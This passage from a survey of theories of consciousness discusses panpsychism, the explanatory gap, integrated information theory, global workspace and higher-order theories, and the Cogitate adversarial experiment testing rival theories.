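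Panpsychists can use the comparison with liquidity again. Just as water is liquid although its molecules are not, human experience might come from experiences that are nothing like ours. But this proposal faces what philosophers now call the combination problem, which William James described in 1890. However closely you pack a hundred feelings together, he wrote, each remains the same feeling it always was. If the group as a whole also had a feeling, that would be a hundred-and-first feeling and an entirely new fact.

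Goff (2006), in *Experiences Don't Sum*, uses the problem against Strawson. Suppose that each of a billion particles in someone's brain feels slightly pained. It is hard to see why there should also be a person in pain. Goff finds getting the person's pain from the particles' pains as unintelligible as getting experience from matter that has none, so he thinks Strawson is left with the brute emergence he wanted to avoid.

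Goff also thinks that combining experiences leads to a contradiction. Ten particles, each in slight pain, might together make up something in severe pain. A feeling is exactly as it feels, so if the slight pains are parts of the severe one, feeling slightly pained must be part of what it is like to be the larger thing. But the larger thing feels severely pained, not slightly. A panpsychist could reply that pains may add up as weights do, since a heavy sack can have light parts without being light. Goff would say that feelings are unlike weights, but the panpsychist may still deny that a slight pain has to feel the same when it is part of a larger one.

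Goff has a good answer to the suggestion that small experiences add up to larger ones in a way that only God can understand. Strawson's argument assumes that we know the nature of our experiences just by having them. Otherwise, for all we know, they might be ordinary, non-experiential brain processes. But if a pain can consist of a billion smaller experiences without our noticing, it might also be the firing of nerve fibres without our noticing.

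Sam Coleman, another commentator, is sympathetic to panpsychism but suggests dropping the idea that every experience has a subject. There would then be no little subjects to add together. Strawson agrees with the logician Gottlob Frege that there can be no experience without someone to have it, and a pain that nobody feels is hard to imagine. Even if there could be such pains, Coleman would still have to explain how experiences without subjects could produce a person who has experiences.

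Panpsychists try to explain consciousness itself, and they explain it by experience in particles, but they cannot say why that would yield experience in a person. Nagel takes the view seriously but complains that it offers "only the form of an explanation without any content." We can picture how small objects make up a large one because they are next to one another in space, but we have no similar idea of how small experiences could combine. It is also hard to see how anyone could investigate this. Nagel points out that we know nothing about the mental side of particles except that it is supposed to explain consciousness in complex organisms, and Strawson admits that his proposal gives scientists nothing to test.

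### What evolution can explain

Even if particles have experiences, we need biology to explain how there came to be animals with experiences like ours. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka give a detailed account in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). They propose that a capacity they call unlimited associative learning would show that a group of animals had already become conscious. Many simple animals can learn that a touch comes before a shock. An animal with unlimited associative learning can also learn to connect reward or danger with a new combination of features, such as a colour, shape and smell it has never met together. It can then use what it has learned to learn more.

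Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that unlimited associative learning requires a brain that can bind features together, attend selectively, hold information over time, assign value to things, and distinguish the animal from its surroundings. Many researchers associate these capacities with consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka think this kind of learning first evolved in the Cambrian period, roughly 500 million years ago, and gave animals a great advantage because they could adapt to new conditions within their lifetimes.

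As an explanation of how a kind of learning arose, this passes all four tests of an outline. It keeps to the learning it is meant to explain, and it names natural selection acting on nervous systems as the cause. We can see why animals that learned more flexibly would tend to leave more offspring. Biologists can also fill in the missing details, for instance by finding out which living animals learn this way and what their brains have in common.

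But to explain the origin of experience as well, Ginsburg and Jablonka have to assume that an animal in which all these capacities work together has experiences. Experiments could support this assumption by showing that people can learn in this way only about things they consciously perceive, but they would not explain why the learning and the experience go together. Ginsburg and Jablonka compare the problem to the origin of life, where biologists explain how the processes of life came to work together and do not look for a further ingredient. Whether the same kind of explanation is enough for experience depends on whether Strawson is right that explaining the copied child's breathing and growth would leave its feelings unexplained.

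Musholt argues more generally that if experience is not the same as any function of the brain, biologists might explain why all the functions evolved without explaining experience. One reader of her post replied that it was unfair to blame evolutionary theory for this, since evolution can only produce what physics allows. Musholt thought Nagel would agree.

How much evolution explains about pain depends on what pain is. If pain is the brain process that pulls the cook's hand away from the stove and keeps it away, it may well have evolved because animals that hurt when injured learned to avoid injury. But if pain is something extra that accompanies the process, and the process alone is enough to move the hand, natural selection would have favoured the process whether or not it hurt. Nagel therefore thinks that if consciousness is irreducible and evolved by something like natural selection,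 it must itself have helped animals survive and reproduce. He accepts that this would mean giving up the usual assumption that only physical causes drive evolution.

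## Is explaining why experiences differ a start on explaining why they exist?

Block's question about the neural basis of an experience has two parts: why the cook feels pain instead of an itch or the taste of lemon, and why the cook feels anything at all. Someone might be able to answer only the first.

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë (2003) distinguish two kinds of explanatory gap. The absolute gap is our inability to explain why there is any experience at all. A comparative gap is an inability to explain why we have one experience rather than another. It can lie between senses, such as why some brain activity goes with seeing rather than hearing, or within a sense, such as why it goes with red rather than green. Hurley and Noë set the absolute gap aside and work on comparative gaps, where they hope to make more progress. They leave open whether closing the comparative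 gaps would help with the absolute one.

Explaining why experiences differ may not be a start on explaining why they exist. The film in a projector explains why the picture on the wall shows a horse and not a boat, but explaining why there is any picture also requires the lamp. An explanation of why the cook feels pain and not an itch may similarly take for granted that the cook feels something. However, experience may have nothing that corresponds to the lamp. If an experience consisted entirely of relations, either among its own parts or to other experiences, then explaining all those relations would explain the whole experience.

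Some philosophers claim to have closed the absolute gap but left a comparative one open. Raleigh, in *Visual Acquaintance, Action & The Explanatory Gap*, mentions several functionalists who argue that zombies are impossible, so any creature that functions as we do must have experiences. At least three of them concede that such a creature might still see the color of tomatoes the way we see the color of cucumbers.

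### A map of colours

Most people can't say much about what red looks like, but they can easily say that it looks more like orange than like blue. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, discuss a research programme built on this fact, the Qualia Structure paradigm. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) The method has three steps:

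1. Show people many pairs of colours and ask how different the two look.
2. Treat the answers as distances and draw a map on which similar colours lie close together. Such a map is a quality space.
3. Look for a set of brain states that differ from one another in the same proportions.

In an invented example, someone rates the difference between colours from 0 to 10, and a researcher measures how much three patterns of activity in that person's brain, K, L and M, differ from one another.

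| Colours | Rated difference | Brain patterns | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | K and L | 10 |
| Red and blue | 6 | K and M | 30 |
| Orange and blue | 7 | L and M | 35 |

Each measured difference is five times the rated one if K goes with red, L with orange and M with blue. None of the five other ways to pair the colours with the patterns fits. If K went with orange and L with red, for instance, orange should look closer to blue than red does, but this person says the opposite.

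In a real experiment the researcher would know which pattern a red card causes. Ignoring that knowledge tests whether the structure alone settles the pairing. Hendren and colleagues describe a study by Kawakita and colleagues that did something similar with people's judgements of 93 colours. A computer lined up one person's map with another's without assuming that red corresponds to red, and the maps of people with typical colour vision largely agreed.

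A match between the map and the brain would explain why red looks more like orange than like blue, since K is more like L than like M. We could also predict that if the researcher produced a pattern halfway between K and L, the person would see a reddish orange. And if we assume that these patterns come with colour experiences, the match would give us a reason to think that K comes with red and not blue.

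The argument depends heavily on that assumption. The distances between three towns that lie 20, 60 and 70 kilometres apart match the ratings just as well as the brain patterns do, yet nobody thinks the towns experience colour. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made the more general point that we learn very little about something from a purely relational description, because such descriptions are so easy to satisfy.

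### Swapped colours

Sometimes a match doesn't even determine which experience goes with which pattern. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square. Neighbouring colours differ by 5, and opposite colours, such as red and green, by about 7. If red and green trade places, every distance stays the same. There are 24 ways to pair the four colours with four brain patterns, and if the patterns form the same square, eight of those pairings preserve every distance.

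This is a version of an old puzzle about someone whose colour experiences are swapped. They would see tomatoes as we see cucumbers, but would have learned to call them red and rate the similarity of every pair of colours as we do. A match between ratings and brain patterns would hold for them and for us, so it couldn't explain why we see tomatoes as we do and not as they do.

The puzzle depends on the symmetry of the square. If red and yellow differed by 4 instead of 5, swapping red with green would change the ratings. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer has argued that real colour space is similarly lopsided. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who saw lemons as vivid blue and cornflowers as vivid yellow would say that the cornflowers were lighter.

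But Palmer also describes a change that would be harder to detect, in which all colours look a little darker to one person than to another (Silverman, 2017, *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness*). If yellow, red and blue have a lightness of 70, 50 and 30 for me and 60, 40 and 20 for you, the differences between them are the same for both of us. A complete map might rule this out, because it would include black, and nothing can look darker than black. Even so, a map with only one possible pairing would still fit the three towns if there were enough towns in the right places.

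### Seeing with the skin

Hurley and Noë doubt that we should look for a match inside the brain. They say that a microscopic visitor to the visual system couldn't tell from the activity around it whether anyone was seeing red, or seeing anything, much as Leibniz said of his mill. They also point out that activity in the same part of the brain can accompany different experiences. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex is active while they read Braille. When researchers disrupted this area with magnetic pulses, the readers missed dots or felt extra ones. The same pulses didn't affect touch in sighted people.

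In other cases, the feeling associated with a brain area stays the same when the area's input changes. After an amputation, the area that used to respond to the arm may start responding to the face, and a touch on the cheek may then feel like a touch on the missing arm.

Hurley and Noë think the difference depends on what people can do. Paul Bach-y-Rita gave blind people a camera connected to a set of vibrators on their skin. At first they felt only the vibrations. With practice, they began to report objects at a distance, some partly hiding others, but only if they controlled the camera themselves. Things seen through the camera loomed as the wearer approached, swung to the right when the wearer turned left, and disappeared behind nearer things. Vision follows these rules, unlike touch. According to Hurley and Noë's sensorimotor account, seeing depends on a practical grasp of such rules,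 which the wearers had acquired through their skin.

The amputees had no such chance to learn, because an experimenter stroked their cheeks. Hurley and Noë predict that if the amputees stroked their own cheeks in front of a mirror, a feeling in the face would replace the feeling in the missing arm.

Silverman applies the account to colours. The light reaching the eye from a red surface changes in a characteristic way as the surface or the viewer moves. Researchers could map these patterns and compare the result with the colour space. Kevin O'Regan and his colleagues found that the colours most widely recognised across languages belong to surfaces whose patterns are especially simple to describe.

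Hurley and Noë say that once people hear which rules go with vision, they understand why following those rules should be like seeing rather than hearing, and feel no need to ask again. Their satisfaction is weak support for the account, since a four-year-old may be just as satisfied with a made-up explanation about elves.

Dung, in *Against the explanatory argument for enactivism*, objects that theories about the brain can do equally well. He agrees that a bare description of neurons explains nothing about experience, but says the same of a bare description of neurons, limbs and objects. The sensorimotor account becomes illuminating only when it adds a more abstract idea, the grasp of rules, and a brain theory can add abstract ideas too. On the global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. If the neurons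 involved detect red things, it makes sense that the person experiences something red.

Dung is right that both sides use abstract ideas. But his example explains what the experience is about, not how it looks, since the neurons of someone with swapped colours would also detect red things. The sensorimotor account better explains why seeing differs from touching, because we can recognise its rules in our own experience of seeing.

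O'Regan's account has no better answer to the absolute question. According to Silverman, O'Regan accepts that someone could follow all the rules of vision without being conscious of anything, like a driver deep in conversation who steers through traffic without noticing it. O'Regan adds that conscious perception also requires being able to think and talk about what one sees. This distinguishes the attentive driver from the absent-minded one, but explaining such abilities is one of Chalmers's easy problems.

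### Why pain is unpleasant

Farkas (2021) points out in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap* that Levine's original complaint was comparative. She thinks he was wrong to look for a direct fit between C-fibre firing and the feeling of pain, and that we should first ask what job C-fibre firing does and then which feeling suits that job.

Pain is very well suited to the job of, roughly, responding to injury and making us protect ourselves. It is unpleasant, so we try to stop it. It has a location, which directs us to the injured part, and it usually gets worse as the damage does. Smells would be much less useful. Suppose a hurt knee caused a smell of onion and a hurt hand a smell of burnt toast. Someone who fell on both would have to distinguish the two smells before knowing where to look.

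Pleasure would fit pain's role even less well. Someone who believed that all pleasure was sinful might recoil from it, but Farkas notes that we can make sense of this only because pleasure is still playing its ordinary role. So she can explain why C-fibre firing goes with pain and not with pleasure by pointing to the role it plays in human beings, which pain suits.

She also thinks a version of Mary could work this out. This Mary has had all the usual experiences and has studied the brain, but nobody has told her which brain processes go with which experiences. Once she knew what C-fibres do, she could match them with pain. It would be harder to match a brain process with red, because no function suits red as obviously as avoiding injury suits pain.

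Farkas has to mean that pain feels bad and that people avoid it because of the bad feeling. If "unpleasant" just meant "such that people avoid it", then saying that people avoid pain because it is unpleasant would be as empty as saying that opium makes people sleepy because it makes people sleepy. There is some evidence that the bad feeling and the avoidance are connected. Certain kinds of brain damage can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, and the unpleasantness, rather than the sensation, seems to produce the avoidance.

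But if the bad feeling is why the cook avoids the stove, the feeling must have effects. A dualist who thinks the brain process alone causes the avoidance can't accept this explanation as it stands. A physicalist can accept it by identifying the feeling with part of the brain process, but Farkas's argument does not establish that identity, and she says that closing the comparative gap is not an argument for physicalism.

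When Levine's hydraulic aliens are injured, their valves do what our C-fibres do. Farkas's argument implies that anything the aliens feel at that moment is probably more like pain than like pleasure, but it does not establish whether they feel anything.

She admits that her approach can't explain why some of the brain's visual processes give us experience while others guide our movements without, it seems, giving us any. She is also unsure whether it can explain why a pain has exactly the intensity it has, since a slightly stronger one would serve the same purpose. She suggests, and a dualist such as Chalmers would agree, that we may have to accept that the world contains experiences, just as we may have to accept that it contains certain particles.

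### Starting from experience

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is meant to close both gaps with one method. Most theories start with the brain and work towards experience. In his encyclopedia entry *Integrated information theory*, Tononi (2015) accepts that this can't be done and starts with experience instead. He looks for features that every experience must have, then asks what a physical system would need to be like to have corresponding features. The table describes the main features in plain terms.

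| Every experience | The physical system |
|---|---|
| exists for itself, not for an onlooker | must affect itself |
| is this one and not another | must be in a state that picks out a particular cause and effect |
| is a single whole | must lose something if it is cut into parts |
| has definite limits | must be more integrated than any system that overlaps with it |
| has a structure | must contain groups of units whose causes and effects overlap |

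The third row is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose two switches each copy the other's position at every step. You can predict the pair's next state from its current state, but you no longer can if you cut the connections between the switches, so the pair is integrated. If each switch kept its own position instead, cutting the connections would make no difference, and the pair would not count as one system under the theory.

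Once researchers have found a system that meets the requirements, they list the causes and effects of every group of units within it and note how these overlap. The result is a cause–effect structure. According to the theory, the experience is identical to this structure, the structure's total integrated information (Φ) is the quantity of consciousness, and its shape determines what the experience is like.

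Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, use visual space as an example. When we look at a page, we can pick out spots of different sizes. Every spot except the smallest contains others, every spot except the whole field lies inside others, and neighbouring spots overlap. In a row of five units, A to E, each connected in both directions to its neighbours, there are 31 ways to choose one or more units. A choice counts as part of the structure only if it can't be divided without cutting a connection, so BCD counts but A and C together don't. This leaves the 15 unbroken runs, which contain and overlap one another as stretches of a line do. If the connections run in only one direction, the structure has a direction too, and Grasso and colleagues compare this to the way each moment seems to slip into the past.

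Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call these accounts a notable achievement and say no other major theory has accounts of space and time like them. But they point out that the calculations apply only to very simple model systems. The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. A brain's next state also depends on its earlier states, at least as scientists normally describe it, so the theory does not yet define a value of Φ for a brain.

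Colour is harder for the theory than space, because nobody can find parts in the redness of red by introspection. Hendren and colleagues think that each colour corresponds to a structure produced by a tight cluster of neurons, but they call this a placeholder. To fill it in, they suggest turning from introspection to the method of quality spaces, by working out the structures for several colours and checking whether the differences between them match people's similarity ratings.

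### Can a shared structure explain the identity?

Hendren and colleagues think that a structural match would not by itself explain experience. If researchers start from physics and identify an experience with a neural process or cognitive function, the identity will seem brute, however closely the two structures match. They direct this criticism at theories that start from physics, not specifically at the Qualia Structure paradigm, which doesn't claim to be a complete theory of consciousness.

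Hendren and colleagues believe that their own theory escapes the charge because it derives its physical requirements from experience. In their theory, an experience is a structure that exists for itself, and it is identical to a causal structure that the system has through its effects on itself. They call this idea of intrinsic structure "the explanatory glue between the phenomenal and the physical."

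This does deal with the three towns, because although the distances between them match a set of ratings, the towns do not form an integrated system that acts on itself. The theory also gives a criterion for which systems have experiences, which a match alone does not.

However, reasoning from experience to physical requirements shows at most what a conscious system must be like. A detective may work out from a footprint that the burglar wore size ten boots, but it doesn't follow that everyone in size ten boots is a burglar. To infer experience from the requirements, we also need the claim that whatever meets them is conscious, which is what we wanted explained.

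The link between experience and causal power may also seem stronger than it is because "intrinsic" is used in two senses. The cook's pain is intrinsic in the sense that it exists for the cook, while a pair of switches has intrinsic causal power in the sense that the switches affect each other. It is not obvious why anything should exist for the switches. Mindt (2017) makes a related objection in *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory*. The theory's notion of information concerns only structure and dynamics, so if Chalmers is right that these yield only more structure and dynamics, it leaves the explanatory gap open.

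Supporters of the theory can reply that all quality is structure, so once the structure is explained, nothing is left to explain. This is most plausible for space. Perhaps the visual field is extended just because its spots contain and overlap one another. The reply is much less plausible for red, where the theory has only a placeholder instead of a worked-out account.

Even the case of space is less clear than it looks. Barrett and colleagues say that, according to the theory, a grid of inactive logic gates would have an experience of empty space. The arrangement of the gates explains why the experience would be of space and not of passing time. The theory's explanation for why the gates would experience anything is that the experience is their cause–effect structure. Experiments might give us good reason to believe this, but like the owner of the safe, we would still have no idea how it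 could be true.

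## Do the leading scientific theories offer an acceptable outline?

Unlike integrated information theorists, most scientists who study consciousness start with the brain, but they try to explain different things. Some want to know what makes a mental state conscious, such as why the cook is aware of the burned hand but not of the pressure of the shoes. Others want to know what makes a creature conscious, such as how a waking cook differs from one under anaesthetic, or from an oyster. A theory could explain both without explaining why there is any experience at all.

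*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) describes a public debate in 2022 at which supporters of rival theories had to say what they were explaining and how. They disagreed about what consciousness is, how to recognise a conscious state and what a theory of consciousness has to do.

### Global workspace theory

People recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their balance without being aware of how they do it. But as Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out, at any moment a small part of the information in a person's brain is available for almost any purpose. The person can talk about it, keep it in mind, combine it with other thoughts and use it to solve problems. Global workspace theorists think this is the information the person is conscious of. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the idea in the 1980s, and since 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and his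 colleagues have been working out how the brain might make information available in this way.

Suppose the cook touches the hot pan in the middle of a conversation:

1. Specialised circuits register the heat and where it is. None of this is conscious yet, and a weak signal, or one that arrives while the cook is attending to something else, may get no further.
2. If the signal is strong enough and gets the cook's attention, neurons with long fibres amplify it. They link the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with regions farther back. Past a certain threshold their activity suddenly spreads and keeps itself going, which Dehaene calls ignition.
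3. These neurons suppress competing information and send the pain signal to many other parts of the brain. The cook can now say what happened, remember it and decide to run the hand under the tap.

Dehaene cites an experiment in which Pieter Roelfsema's team showed monkeys a dot so faint that they sometimes missed it. Neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported seeing the dot. Prefrontal neurons ignited whenever the monkeys reported seeing a dot, even when there was none. Workspace theorists also think the workspace handles only one thing at a time, which can explain why someone busy with one task may become aware of a second signal late.

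As an account of how information becomes available for thought and speech, the theory passes all four tests of an outline. If the brain sends information to the systems for speech and memory, it is clear why the person can report and remember it. Researchers can also investigate what is still missing, such as how prefrontal neurons encode the details of a scene.

Dehaene also wants the theory to explain what a person experiences. Chalmers had already objected in 1995 that nothing in Baars's theory explains why we experience the information in the workspace. It seems that the cook's pain signal could ignite, spread and produce the swearing without the cook feeling any pain.

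Defenders of the theory can reply that there is nothing more to explain. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, calls the hard problem a chimera and recommends asking instead, once something reaches consciousness, "then what happens?" He thinks a detailed enough answer would dissolve the hard problem by explaining the convictions, some of them illusory, that make people believe in one. Dehaene similarly claims, in a caption in Mudrik and colleagues, that "what we experience as consciousness is the availability of information".

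Like the identity theorists, Dehaene still needs to give some idea of how availability could be the throbbing in the cook's hand. Deflationists will think he has done so once he has explained everything the throbbing does, but Block will disagree.

The same disagreement affects what we can infer about animals from the theory. Dehaene thinks monkeys and crows become conscious of things through ignition and broadcasting, as people do. If he is right about people, that is good evidence that crows have experiences. But some animals may share information among only a few systems, or without sudden ignition. To decide whether those animals have experiences, we would need to know which features of the human workspace matter for experience, and why.

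### Recurrent processing theory

Victor Lamme thinks that experience begins before information reaches the workspace. When someone looks at a picture, signals first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas, which pick out colours, shapes, movements and even faces. The higher areas then send signals back to the lower ones, and the exchange continues. This recurrent processing, as it is called, helps the brain work out which lines and patches belong together. If the person attends to the picture, the exchange spreads to the front of the brain, and the person can remember and report what was there.

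Lamme says his theory began as a set of observations. In anaesthetised animals, the forward sweep still occurs but the recurrent exchanges don't. The same is true under masking, in which experimenters usually show a second image so soon after the first that people don't notice the first. Lamme concludes that exchanges within the visual cortex are enough for a visual experience, and that the front of the brain is needed only for knowing about the experience and reporting it.

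People could then have experiences they are unable to report. Workspace theorists would call the same brain activity preconscious, and higher-order theorists would call it unconscious. Lamme admits in Mudrik and colleagues that the choice can seem "almost a matter of taste", since it depends on how one defines consciousness. He suggests starting instead from what conscious vision is like. The brain has 30 or 40 visual areas, yet we see one scene, and we see more in it than the light alone specifies. Recurrent exchanges could explain both, because they let areas that handle different features combine their information to form an interpretation.

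So the theory passes the third test as an explanation of why vision is unified, much as Crick and Koch's oscillations pass it as an explanation of binding. It is less clear why exchanging signals should feel like anything. Two nerve cells that excite each other also exchange signals, and few people think the cells have experiences. Lamme can answer that the exchanges matter only because they organise what we see, which two cells could not do. But a critic can then ask why organising information should feel like anything.

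The theory also has trouble with the fourth test, which requires that inquiry could fill the blanks in the outline. The most important blank is whether people have an experience when the exchanges stay within the visual cortex, and researchers can't find out by asking them. Lamme can argue that if the exchanges perform the same function whether or not the person reports anything, the person probably has an experience in both cases. This is reasonable if experience depends on that function, but workspace theorists deny that it does.

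### Carruthers's higher-order theory

Higher-order theorists think a mental state is conscious when the person represents that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* treats the feel of experience as the hardest thing for these theories to explain. The theories are most appealing in cases where people's performance does not match their experience. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to the visual cortex can often guess correctly about objects they say they cannot see. A higher-order theorist can say that these people perceive the objects but do not represent themselves as perceiving them.

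David Rosenthal thinks a perception becomes conscious when the person actually has a suitable thought about it. Carruthers found this implausible, because we would need an enormous number of thoughts to be conscious of everything in view. In the version he defended in the early 2000s, the perception only has to be available to a system that could think about it:

1. A ripe tomato causes a perception that represents red.
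2. The perception enters a short-term store, where several systems can use it. One is the system we use to think about minds, which has the concept of something *seeming* red.
3. What a signal represents depends partly on what its users can do with it. A bee's dance represents where the nectar is partly because other bees use it to find nectar. In the same way, because the system for thinking about minds can use the perception, the perception represents seeming red as well as red.
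4. The person is now in a state that represents both the tomato's colour and how it looks. According to Carruthers, being in such a state is what phenomenal consciousness is.

Carruthers tried to explain experience itself entirely in terms of what states represent and how the brain uses them. He also took the third test seriously. When we talk about what seeing red is like, we mean how it seems to the person who sees it, and his theory contains a state that represents exactly that.

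Critics doubt that representing how something seems is enough to make it seem that way to anyone. A novelist can represent a character's pain on a page without the page feeling anything. Carruthers could reply that the page does not guide anybody's thoughts about their own perceptions. But guiding those thoughts is just another function, and Block would ask why performing it should feel like anything. The theory also has the strange implication that a thought nobody is having can affect whether the cook's hand hurts. Carruthers answered that the capacity to have the thought is enough to change what the state represents. Even so, on his view, if a surgeon cut the pain's connection to the system for thinking about minds, the pain would stop hurting, although that system had done nothing with it.

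Carruthers's theory has a further problem with creatures that cannot think about their own minds. If neither of Block's two infants had any concept of how things seem, the theory would imply that neither felt pain. Carruthers accepted a similar conclusion about most animals. He later gave up the theory for a version of global workspace theory.

### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers can test theories like these against each other without agreeing on what would explain experience. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, along with researchers who favoured neither. They agreed in advance on what each side expected and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and *Adversarial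 testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The experiment had 256 participants. Of these, 120 were scanned with fMRI, which shows fairly precisely where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which is better at showing when. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. The pictures faced different ways, and each stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot particular targets, such as one face and one object. When those were the targets, letters were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could study what happens when people see something they don't need to act on.

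| | Integrated information theorists expected | Workspace theorists expected | The researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what someone sees | The back of the brain reveals most, and the front adds nothing | The prefrontal cortex reveals both the kind of picture and which way it faces | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned. The front added nothing. |
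| How long the activity lasts | The back stays active as long as the picture lasts | The front has a burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active. The front had the burst at the start but not the one at the end. |
| Which areas act together | Visual areas stay in step with one another as long as the picture lasts | Visual areas link up briefly with the prefrontal cortex | Visual areas were in step only briefly. The agreed measure did not show the expected link with the front, but an exploratory one did. |

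The most serious failure for global workspace theory was the missing burst of activity when a picture disappeared. The person's experience changes at that moment, so the workspace should update. The team checked 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, and none showed the expected bursts at both the picture's appearance and its disappearance, although the same analysis found this pattern at ten sites in visual areas. For integrated information theory, the worst result was that activity in the visual areas did not stay synchronized. The theory's supporters think that what someone experiences depends on how the parts of a network affect one another, so they had expected the synchronization to last as long as the experience.

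Each side replied in a supplement to the paper. Boly, Koch and Tononi think the results support their claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for experience. They suggest the researchers may have missed the lasting connection because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also think the researchers may have looked for it at the wrong frequency.

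Dehaene emphasises that the prefrontal cortex did ignite when pictures appeared, even ones that didn't matter to the task. He thinks there may have been no burst when a picture disappeared because participants had already begun thinking about something else and didn't notice. He also objects that nobody tested the mathematics of integrated information theory, and that neurons at the back of the brain keep responding to pictures under general anaesthesia.

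Dehaene's point about anaesthesia is good. All the participants had a working prefrontal cortex throughout the experiment, so the results can't show that the back of the brain is sufficient without it. His explanation of the missing burst is weaker, because the experiment relied on the assumption that people would experience each picture for as long as it lasted. But he suggests checking it by having an object move behind a screen, which would give people more reason to notice its disappearance.

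*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the results matter more for what they show about the measurements than for what they show about the theories. Some higher-order theorists also expect the prefrontal cortex to supply the details of what we see, so the missing details are a problem for them too. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

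### What finding the place and time would tell us

If the prefrontal cortex had shown both bursts and revealed every detail of every picture, that would have been strong evidence that experiences go with activity in the workspace. A workspace theorist could then say that the activity is the experience, but a dualist would have expected the same recordings and could say that a law of nature connects the two. Chalmers co-wrote the paper, and nothing in the experiment required him to give up his dualism.

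Knowing where and when something happens can still help explain it. By about 1915, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students had good evidence that genes lie along chromosomes, but nobody could yet say how a chromosome stores hereditary information. The discovery was useful because biologists knew to look for something in the chromosome that cells could copy and that affected how an organism grew. If neuroscientists found where and when experience occurs in the brain, they would know which brain activity to study, but they would not have a comparable idea of what to look for in it.

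Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested where the brain might carry out what each theory describes, because the central ideas are hard to test directly. If a prediction about the prefrontal cortex fails, a workspace theorist can suggest that the workspace is somewhere else and keep the idea that consciousness is global broadcasting.

### Intervening on experience

We also can't tell from brain recordings which activity matters. Some of the activity that goes with an experience may be an effect of it, such as activity that prepares the person to report it. In *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, Klein and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend looking for difference makers instead of correlates. Changing a difference maker would change a person's experience.

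In *How experimental neuroscientists can fix the hard problem of consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2020) think experiments of this kind could move science past the hard problem. They rely on an interventionist view of explanation, which holds that we explain something by showing how it would change if other things were different. In their view, a materialist has to explain why the brain and experience are related in one way rather than another. Their companion paper, *First-person interventions and the meta-problem of consciousness*, traces much of our puzzlement to how arbitrary this relation seems.

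Klein and Barron call a change to the relation between two things a second-order intervention, and they want neuroscientists to learn how to make such changes to the relation between brain activity and experience. For example, someone who turns the knob of a dimmer switch can control the light without knowing why a quarter turn gives a particular brightness. An electrician who can rewire the switch so that the same turn gives a different brightness knows what the relation between turn and brightness depends on.

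Some amputees feel a touch on the cheek as if it were on their missing arm, and they are a possible test case. If researchers could make the feeling move to the face and back, they would learn why activity in the same brain area feels like a touch on one part of the body rather than another.

Klein and Barron think it especially important that people be able to do this to themselves safely and reliably. A researcher could alter her own brain, watch the readings and notice her experience change as she had predicted. She would not need anyone else's description, and after enough practice the relation between brain and experience might stop seeming arbitrary to her.

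Being able to control consciousness may not be enough to explain it, however. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher John Searle, who describes three stages of research. Scientists first find what correlates with consciousness, then test whether it is a cause by trying to use it to switch consciousness on and off. Finally, they look for a general theory that answers the question "Why should these causes produce these effects?" Searle thought this last stage was a long way off.

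Second-order interventions might answer part of Searle's question by showing why activity in one area of the brain produces a feeling in the arm when the rest of the brain is wired in a certain way. But every such intervention changes something physical. Nobody could change only the experience while keeping the brain and its surroundings exactly the same. That is impossible if physicalism is true, and it would require changing a law of nature if dualism is true. So no experiment can vary the relation between the whole physical state and the experience, which is the relation that puzzles Levine and Block.

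A researcher who experimented on herself might stop finding this relation puzzling, but that could just be habit, as with Rowlands's pupils and the rigid lattice. That would not bother someone who thinks an explanation only has to let us predict and control what it explains. Klein and Barron's programme would meet that standard, and it could also explain many of the differences between experiences.

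### Seven questions for a theory

A theory may also answer several good questions about consciousness but leave out the one about experience. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) proposes seven questions that any theory should address. The table shows roughly how a global workspace theorist might answer them.

| Question | A workspace theorist's answer |
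|---|---|
| How can a physical or computational system have experiences? | Experience is the global availability of information, though critics say this leaves out how it feels. |
| Why is the one who experiences also the one who acts? | Information in the workspace guides action, but this only begins to explain why there is one subject. |
| Does consciousness have effects? | Yes, if it is broadcasting, because broadcasting changes what the rest of the brain does. |
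| Why do we lose consciousness in deep sleep or under anaesthetic? | The workspace no longer ignites and broadcasts normally. |
| What is consciousness for? | It lets specialised systems share information flexibly. |
| Why do experiences have the contents they do? | Different patterns of workspace activity carry different information. |
| Does the theory apply to other kinds of system? | Yes. Any system with the right organisation would count, possibly including a machine. |

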